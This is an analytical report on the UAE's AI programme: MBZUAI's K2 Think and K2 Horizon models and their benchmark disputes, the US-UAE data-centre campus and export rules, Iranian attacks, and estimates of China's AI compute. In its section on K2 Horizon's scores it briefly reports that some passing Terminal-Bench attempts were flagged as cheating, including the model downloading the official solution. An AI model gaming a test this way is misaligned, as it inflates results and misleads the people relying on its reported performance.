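K2 Think, released in September 2025, brought MBZUAI wide attention. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) claimed that the system, with 32 billion parameters, matched or surpassed much larger ones, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS 120B. Storyboard18's *MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a low-cost reasoning model* (2025) reports that MBZUAI, in collaboration with G42, built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rather than on a model it had trained itself, and tested it on Cerebras hardware.

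MBZUAI built K2 Think from the pre-trained model Qwen, training it first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. When a user asked a question, a second model first wrote a plan. K2 Think then produced three answers, and the system chose the best.

Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that K2 Think's training data included at least 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests, and about 22% of the problems in a coding test. They also objected that K2 Think got three attempts and help from a second model of unstated size, while its rivals got one attempt unaided. Another objection was that the comparison ran GPT-OSS at medium rather than high reasoning effort.

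The way the scores were averaged also helped K2 Think. Its mathematics score was 68.0, against 67.2 for GPT-OSS 120B and 64.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. That average gave every problem equal weight, and 173 of the 263 problems came from Omni-MATH-HARD, the only one of the four tests on which K2 Think beat both rivals. Weighting the four tests equally puts K2 Think last with 76.6, behind DeepSeek-V3.1 at 77.8 and GPT-OSS 120B at 78.5.

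K2 Think's makers defend the results on the grounds that it is a system rather than a bare model. Cheng and colleagues had credited the results partly to "strategic inference-time enhancements", so the extra attempts were part of the system they claimed to have built. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about three attempts, though a fair test would have given the rivals three as well. It does not address the overlap with the training data, and the headline claim should be discounted. MBZUAI deserves some credit for using public training data, because the ETH researchers could not have checked a closed model for overlap in the same way.

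Later versions dropped the Chinese base. In December 2025 the K2 Team published *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a base model built from scratch. The team found that it outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, by then more than a year old, and approached Qwen3-235B. K2 Think V2, with 70 billion parameters, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI (2026) announced it as the first version to be open from end to end, and MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it the institute's "first fully sovereign reasoning model". "Fully sovereign" is generous, because the fine-tuning data that the team released with K2-V2 consisted mostly of answers written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

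### K2 Horizon

K2 Horizon is a set of six models, from a 0.9-billion-parameter model for phones to a 375-billion-parameter flagship. The flagship is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 192 small sub-networks, and each token passes through eight of them, selected for that token, plus one that is always on, so the model uses only 23.6 billion parameters per token.

The compute estimates below for K2 Horizon include the later training stages that extend the model to long texts, but not reinforcement learning or fine-tuning.

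| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 32 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

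The UAE's best model of 2026 took less than two-thirds as much compute as its best model of 2023. The team used Nvidia H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the flagship run would need about 1.7 million chip-hours, or $3.3 million at the 2024 rental price that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic. The actual cost was certainly higher, since this estimate leaves out experiments, failed stretches of training and the other five models, but a wealthy state could still afford many runs of this size.

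Much of the improvement came from data. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. For example, the team collected 250 million mathematics problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 120B solve them. It did not check most of the solutions, arguing that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict filtering would discard those steps and make the data less varied.

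The team also had to decide how to mix its data sources. It trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixes, fitted scaling laws to the results and predicted scores for larger models, an exercise few organisations can run. In the largest of these runs, at 1.5 billion parameters, a mix heavy in instruction-style data scored 40.5 and a web-heavy mix scored 36.6. The predicted ranking reversed at about 31 billion parameters, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the other. The team chose the web-heavy mix based on this prediction. Nobody has trained the rejected mix at full scale, so it remains unknown whether the choice was right.

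Keeping the flagship's training stable was harder. The model's error sometimes jumped suddenly, and engineers or monitoring software had to go back to an earlier saved copy 40 times. At one point the run restarted from the same copy more than 40 times before going back to an even earlier one allowed training to continue.

After pre-training, the team used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, science and instruction following, then merged their parameters into one model. This raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 37.8% to 46.1%. Fine-tuning on examples written mainly by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then raised it to 70.2%. About three-quarters of the total gain came in the stage that relied on Chinese models, although part of that gain came from learning the format the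 test requires.

### How far behind the frontier?

The K2 Team compared its flagship with four other open-weight models from about the same time. The flagship came first on two benchmarks and second on eight. The scores below also include Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which the team compared only with its own 32-billion-parameter model.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open) | Qwen3.8 27B (Chinese, open) | GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) |
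|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (office and software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | – | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 48.0 | 31.1 | 37.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

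Qwen, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, beat K2 Horizon, the UAE's 375-billion-parameter flagship, on six of the nine measures they share, while doing a similar amount of arithmetic per token. K2 Horizon did better on physics, factual recall and avoiding made-up answers. The main comparison leaves out Kimi K3, the model the team chose as a teacher.

The closed models in the table were not the strongest available either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI began offering its most powerful model to selected customers on the day K2 Horizon came out. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, gave K2 Horizon 47 on its index of general capability, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That was rapid progress from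 a low starting point, but K2 Horizon did not regain the place that Falcon 180B had briefly held among downloadable models.

These scores are more trustworthy than K2 Think's were. The team searched its training data for questions from the benchmarks it reports and removed more than 88,000 documents, though its method cannot catch paraphrased or translated questions. It also had another model review the 500 Terminal-Bench attempts that passed, and that model flagged 24 as cheating, including some in which K2 Horizon had downloaded the official solution. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%.

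### What the UAE can do alone

Emirati institutions can now carry out every stage of building a large model, from collecting text to reinforcement learning. The best evidence is K2 Horizon, whose team has published its code, training logs and 380 intermediate copies of the models. Eric Xing, founder of the Abu Dhabi institute that released the models, told Reuters that the release should let researchers retrace the development and reproduce the results (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). The promised training data were missing at launch (Cornelißen, *K2 Horizon*, 2026), but by November the team listed 21.6 terabytes of them.

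Only some of the expertise is in the UAE. Cornelißen notes that the institute, founded in May 2025, works in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. If relations with Washington worsened, the UAE might keep the code but lose some of the people who know how to use it.

K2 Horizon also draws heavily on foreign work. Its chips and several of its largest public datasets come from Nvidia. The three mid-sized dense models take their basic dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3, and the expert layers follow a DeepSeek design. American and Chinese models generated most of the synthetic data.

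Nobody can take back a downloaded model or a published design, so MBZUAI could keep using GPT-OSS and Kimi K3 even if their makers never released another model, though these teachers would gradually fall behind the frontier. The team got more out of a teacher by having a helper model with access to the correct solution give hints on tasks the teacher had failed. This raised the share of tasks with at least one successful example from 54% to 73%, but the method still requires tasks with known solutions and a capable teacher. The UAE's dependence on foreign chips is a harder constraint, because each larger training run needs more of them and the country has no domestic substitute for Nvidia's.

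## What is the UAE building, and on what terms with the United States?

The UAE is building one of the world's largest data-centre campuses in Abu Dhabi, mostly for American companies to use, and the US government decides who may receive chips there. The two countries announced 5 gigawatts of capacity in May 2025. By December 2026 an Emirati developer had finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total, and was starting to test them. Between those dates, the United States made it much easier to ship chips to the UAE, and Iran damaged two Amazon data centres there.

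### Sheikh Tahnoun and his companies

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and the chairman of its council on AI. He also controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company that built Jais with MBZUAI. G42's subsidiaries include Khazna Data Centers, which develops data centres, and Core42, which sells cloud computing. In 2024, G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, set up the investment firm MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs. MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

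The United States wants the UAE to keep American chips away from China. The Emirati official best placed to enforce that also controls G42, the largest Emirati buyer of the chips. He can quickly make G42 keep a promise, but he would also have to police the company's compliance.

### Condor Galaxy and the Microsoft deal

G42 located its first very large purchase of AI computing in California. In July 2023 G42 and Cerebras announced Condor Galaxy, a planned network of nine AI supercomputers. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, about the width of a dinner plate, while other companies cut a wafer into dozens of chips. The first machine, in Santa Clara, linked 64 Cerebras systems and cost about $100 million. The companies rated it at 4 exaflop/s of AI arithmetic. A second machine of the same size followed in California, and in March 2024 the companies announced a third for Dallas,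 twice as fast as the first.

G42 paid for these machines and Cerebras ran them. They were in the United States, under American law, so G42 needed no export licence. The Jais developers trained their first model on the Santa Clara machine. Cerebras depended on the arrangement at least as much as G42 did. When it filed to go public in 2024, it disclosed that G42 had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year. G42 has since agreed to deploy a Cerebras-powered supercomputer in India, according to *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026).

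Bringing advanced chips to Abu Dhabi itself was harder, mainly because of G42's links to China. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms, and in January 2024 the chairman of the US House of Representatives' China committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. Its chief executive had already said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both its Chinese suppliers and its American partners.

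Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems and run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and compliance after consulting the US and UAE governments. In effect, Microsoft vouched for G42, which suited officials in Washington because they can pressure Microsoft much more easily than a company controlled by an Emirati sheikh.

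### The campus agreement of May 2025

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Trump's administration had announced the end of a rule from Joe Biden's last days in office that would have limited AI chip exports to countries such as the UAE.

The plan was for 10 square miles of data centres running on nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and operates it in partnership with several American companies. The computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the two governments promised to cooperate in checking who the customers are.

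The department described the campus mainly as a place to serve users, not to train models. Nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, and a signal can travel that distance and back through optical fibre in about 32 milliseconds. Short delays help with voice and video but are less important for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, so cheap power, available land and Emirati capital probably matter more to the tenants.

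A week after the unveiling, G42 and its partners announced the first project on the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that builds data centres in the United States. All three are partners in the Emirati project, along with Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco. The companies said G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Khazna as the developer and reports that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and three chip designers about joining the wider campus.

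Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. If a data centre without its computers costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, as Pilz and colleagues report, that would leave $20 billion for roughly half a million chips, or about $40,000 each. The $30 billion therefore probably covers most of the computing equipment as well as the buildings.

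### What the UAE promised in return

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres, Reuters reports. The White House said in 2025 that the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The Commerce Department repeated in July 2026 that the UAE would make matching investments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*.

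Taken literally, this promise would require Emirati investors to arrange about $150 billion in the United States, because the full 5 gigawatts would cost that much at Stargate UAE's price. That is more than all the assets MGX hopes to hold. The investors could borrow much of the money, or count projects that they finance jointly with others. The amount they still have to arrange also depends heavily on whether earlier investments count towards the match. MGX, for example, was one of the first investors in the American Stargate venture in January 2025, before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced.

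Emirati investors may also increase their stake in OpenAI, which is their tenant. OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026, covering energy, investment and public services. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion.

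### From licences to a list of approved buyers

After the May 2025 agreement, exporters still needed US licences to ship chips to the UAE. Five months later, Semafor reported that construction was under way but the US had not yet defined its rules for advanced chips.

Microsoft got chips into the UAE first. In November 2025 it disclosed that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more that September. The total is about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). All 35,000 would draw about 68 megawatts, only a third of what the first two buildings on the campus can supply.

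On 10 July 2026 the department switched from licensing particular shipments to approving particular buyers, under a rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The department applies its licence requirement for advanced AI chips only to certain groups of countries, and to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule moved the UAE from one of these groups to a group made up mostly of close US allies. That change alone would have allowed licence-free exports to the whole country, so the department kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted a short list of recipients.

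| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | To keep the exemption, they must become US companies or win fresh approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
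| MGX | No | The department intends to review licence applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | They can ask for approval, with a decision due within 30 days |

According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS eases US export controls for UAE*, G42 and Core42 are the only two Emirati companies on the list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that chip access is limited to approved entities, although the UAE's general status has improved. The rule also covers transfers within the country. An American cloud company with licence-free chips in Abu Dhabi could not simply sell them to an unapproved Emirati firm, because the final recipient and every end user must be on the list.

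The department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, including its part in Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign that began in February 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the new treatment to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The UAE had been asking for chips for years. Sheikh Tahnoun and other officials went directly to the White House soon after the operation started, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post.

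The deadline for G42 and Core42 is the strangest term. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company, owned mainly by American investors. If it does, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI programme will fall under US jurisdiction wherever its machines are. If it doesn't, it can reapply, but it will need the agreement of whoever runs the Commerce Department at the time. The rule does not define what would make G42 a US company, which matters because a foreign national security adviser controls the firm.

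The rule's favourable treatment of MGX has also raised concerns about a conflict of interest. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement looked like an illegal exchange of money for favours. The White House denies any conflict of interest. The rule contains a single sentence on MGX and gives no reason for the favourable review, so its text is not evidence either way.

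Congress could still tighten the terms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had led the company's sales to Gulf governments, and his departure in November 2026 encouraged lawmakers who wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, said Nvidia's existing deals are based on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but check more carefully where its chips end up.

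### How much of it exists

Khazna announced on 8 December 2026 that it had finished the two campus buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and networks before customers' work begins.

| Stage | Capacity | Position in early December 2026 |
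|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW | Plan under revision, according to people who spoke to Reuters |
| Begun | 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | Under construction since 2025, with crews mobilising for the next part |
| Licensed | No fixed amount | G42's 2025 licence covered about 68 MW of chips, and approved buyers have needed no licence since July 2026 |
| Built | 200 MW | Two buildings finished |
| Working | None reported | Commissioning under way |

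The phrase "first phase" has two meanings in these sources. The Commerce Department used it in 2025 for the full gigawatt. A photo caption in Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) describes the first phase as complete, which can only refer to the first 200 megawatts. The other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE are still to come. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase should be operational before the end of the year. Khazna finished the buildings before that deadline, but had only a few weeks left to get them working.

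The 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 GB300s, according to a calculation Reuters published in May 2025. It used an estimate from the research firm TrendForce that each 72-chip server draws 140 kilowatts. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the same as a GB200, the two buildings could hold roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 180,000 if the 200 megawatts includes cooling and other overhead.

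That would be slightly more than Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, and less than 2% of the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026. If the leading machine has kept growing at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured up to 2025, it is now about five times as large as Colossus was then, and the Abu Dhabi buildings would be about a quarter of its size when full. They would still house a major AI supercomputer, but one far short of the planned 5 gigawatts, so rankings that count planned sites can overstate what the UAE has.

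Some of the UAE's AI capacity is outside the campus. Microsoft's earlier chips were in the country before the campus existed. Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai, which MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) includes in its total of 300 megawatts.

Electricity could become a constraint later. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Running continuously at 5 gigawatts, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, not counting cooling. The first 200 megawatts would need only about 1% of current demand, so the grid is unlikely to delay the early buildings.

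### Iranian attacks and the new plan

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map purportedly showing the site. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. Being near the base could help protect the campus, since an air base has reason to have good air defences, but the base is also one of the first places Iran would aim at.

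State-backed companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building at the site, according to people who spoke to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah for its article *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The later parts of the campus may look very different from the 2025 plan. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising it, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and placing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment to counter drones and missiles, and will likely add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The first gigawatt would probably stay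 where it is, with some added protection.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" against the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. It did not deny the sources' account, and its reply is compatible with that account, since the sources also expected the first stage to continue. The sources were anonymous, but they included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had heard about the discussions, so the general direction of the reported changes is fairly credible. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

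Dispersal would harm this project less than one built purely for training, because the campus's stated purpose was to serve users in the region, which operators can do from many sites. A single 200-megawatt site also holds enough chips for a large training run. Burying the buildings would be only a partial solution. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and both the equipment that removes it and the power lines have to reach the open air.

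### Whose capacity is it?

The campus is in the UAE and is exposed to the dangers there. The UAE supplies the land and power, its courts have jurisdiction, and its air defences have to protect the buildings. American tenants also bear some of the risk, as Amazon's experience in March showed.

Khazna develops the buildings for Stargate UAE, but public descriptions are less clear about who will own the servers inside them, which probably account for most of the $30 billion. If G42 does become mainly American-owned, even the buildings may be Emirati only in location.

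American companies will use most of the computing capacity. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the first cluster, and the 2025 agreement reserves the computing for American cloud companies and approved providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. This would give a ministry in Abu Dhabi fast access to a model running nearby, but OpenAI would control the model and could change or withdraw it. An Emirati model such as K2 Horizon is weaker, but anyone with suitable chips can run it without needing permission.

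The United States has more ways to cut off the capacity than the UAE has to keep it running. The Commerce Department can take a company off the approved list or let an approval lapse, and it keeps export control staff in the UAE to watch where chips go. American operators could stop running the machines, and Nvidia could stop supporting them. None of this would remove chips that G42 already had in its buildings, and the UAE could in theory seize the machines and find other engineers to run them. But it would get no more American chips, and the cluster would soon fall far behind the leading machines. The threat of losing future supply is probably enough to deter a country that wants to stay in the AI business.

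The share that Emirati developers will get is uncertain. News reports during the May 2025 negotiations described a draft that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. At a little under 2 kilowatts per chip, each year's imports would draw about one gigawatt, so about five years of imports would fill a 5-gigawatt campus. However, the July 2026 rule sets no quotas.

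A fifth of the computing capacity in the first two buildings would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which is still a lot by Emirati standards. With that capacity, the K2 Team could in principle repeat the training run for its 375-billion-parameter flagship in about 34 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take less than five months. At the 2024 rental price that Epoch AI assumes for Anthropic, the larger run would cost about $330 million before experiments and failed runs, which is manageable for a country whose investors are putting tens of billions into AI. The UAE could therefore attempt a much larger training run than those for Falcon or K2 Horizon if it gave its own developers enough time on the machines.

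It is less clear whether those developers could import chips themselves. The licence exemption for the Emirati government excludes state-owned companies and grantees, and that exclusion may or may not cover the Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI. Renting from Core42, whose own exemption expires on 6 April 2027, is simpler.

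## How much AI computing does China have, and where does it come from?

In early 2026, China probably had AI chips equal to about 1.8 million H100s within its borders, and Chinese companies rented the equivalent of perhaps another million abroad. Both figures are rough, and the second could be several times too high or too low. The Chinese government's own published total reached 2,592 exaflop/s in September 2026. It roughly matched outside estimates at the end of 2025 but has since grown faster than the known chip supply can easily explain.

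### Targets and official totals

The main state programme, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. It steers work that can tolerate delays, such as model training, from the crowded east coast to places like Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) explains that these regions have more cheap renewable power than they can use. China has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, two and a half times the US total, so electricity limits its AI computing much less than chips do.

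The programme now has eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). CGTN (2026) reports that the hubs hold more than 80% of the country's AI capacity. The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the figure doesn't show how much capacity has moved west. Tao (2025) finds in *China's AI compute centers* that the most advanced sites are in the richest cities, while many western ones still do mostly storage and general-purpose computing.

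China's October 2023 plan set a target of more than 300 exaflop/s of computing power of all kinds by 2025. The country had 197 in August 2023, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). The plan, translated by CSET as *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, put particular weight on supercomputers and on "intelligent" computing, the official term for capacity suited to AI. By the end of 2024 the total was 280 exaflop/s, of which only 90 was intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). China very probably met the target, since it had a year left to add the last 20.

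Three months later the ministry put intelligent computing at 748 exaflop/s (Digital China Summit, 2025). Nobody could have installed that much hardware in a quarter. The ministry had almost certainly changed the precision it counted in, because *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 300 exaflop/s target in 32-bit arithmetic, while Tao labels the June 2025 figure as 16-bit. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at ordinary 32 bits. The ministry also described the 748 exaflop/s as 35% of all Chinese computing, which would imply a total above 2,100 exaflop/s, but the percentage probably still came from the old count.

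The last column below shows how many H100s would have the same 16-bit speed. It assumes all figures from March 2025 onwards use 16-bit arithmetic, though the sources say so only for June 2025 and March 2026.

| Date | Official "intelligent" computing (exaflop/s) | H100s with the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 (old count) | – |
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
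| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.2 or 2.4 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

The December figure comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two June figures come from different official bodies. The industry ministry gave 2,185, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026), and the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The September figure also comes from the ministry. It was 146% higher than a year before, according to 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of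 intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the new target.

### Can the official total be converted into H100s?

A chip's rating in H100-equivalents is about the same at 8-bit and 16-bit precision, because most AI chips run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed. Dividing China's total computing power by the speed of an H100 is therefore less misleading than it may seem. The larger problem is that nobody outside the Chinese government can see what that total includes.

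The total may include chips that are of little use for modern AI. Each chip counts in proportion to its theoretical speed, so a 2019 accelerator adds to the total even if it has too little memory to run a current model. The total also includes sites of all sizes. The ministry reported 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips each in both June and September 2026, although the total rose by 19% in between, so a large part of the growth may have come from expanding those sites or building smaller ones. The total also measures installed capacity, and operators use only part of it.

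Comparisons with other rankings are even less reliable. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) appears to base its headline on a comparison between the ministry's total and China's entries in the TOP500, to which most Chinese owners no longer submit their systems. The article includes a caveat that the two aren't directly comparable.

China's computing capacity has grown faster than the market research firm IDC projected. Tao cites IDC's projection of 1,037 exaflop/s at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. The official count exceeded the first figure by half and had nearly reached the second by September 2026.

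### Estimates from outside

The most detailed public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the China policy newsletter ChinaTalk published in early 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted chips by how China had obtained them, using company filings and Epoch AI's sales data where possible and simulations otherwise.

| Source of computing | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
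| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| *Inside China* | 1.8 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| *Total* | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total matches the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. If the errors are independent, the four estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high, so the true 90% range should be somewhat narrower. But the errors may well be related. For instance, if smuggling was smaller than Zakaria thinks, Chinese companies may have rented more.

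A second ChinaTalk article with the same title, by Nick Corvino, estimates China's computing from the work its AI systems do. It estimates that running models for users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. These chips often sit waiting for requests, so Corvino assumes they are 55% utilised, which implies about 431,000 chips. Training needs another 128,000. Corvino then assumes only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in half-finished clusters or in reserve. That gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total. Corvino and Zakaria didn't compare their work until they had finished.

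The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Corvino's estimate would be 5.6 million chips if 10% were at work and 1.9 million if 30% were. The two adjustments also appear to overlap, since both allow for idle chips. Dividing only the average working load, about 270,000 H100-equivalents including training, by 20% would give roughly 1.4 million. Corvino's method shows that Chinese AI services could plausibly run on far fewer chips than China has, but it can't determine how many that is.

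Epoch AI's figures give better support for Zakaria's count of the chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing at the end of 2025, and that legal imports and domestic production together came to about four times the 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling allegations. Those proportions imply a stock of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, while the Chinese government's total for the same date works out at 1.6 million. Zakaria used a lot of Epoch AI's data, so only the government's figure is independent of the other two.

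Epoch AI has since built a database from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its main result, given on the *Geopolitics of AI* page, is that about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in China. That would be 2 million H100-equivalents, based on Zakaria's world total of 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a much lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and leaves out smuggled chips.

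### Bought, made, smuggled and rented

Legal imports are the best documented part of China's AI chip supply, because the sellers are listed companies. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the United States restricted them in October 2022. Over the next year they bought about 238,000 A800s and H800s, versions that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the rules. The United States then banned those too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

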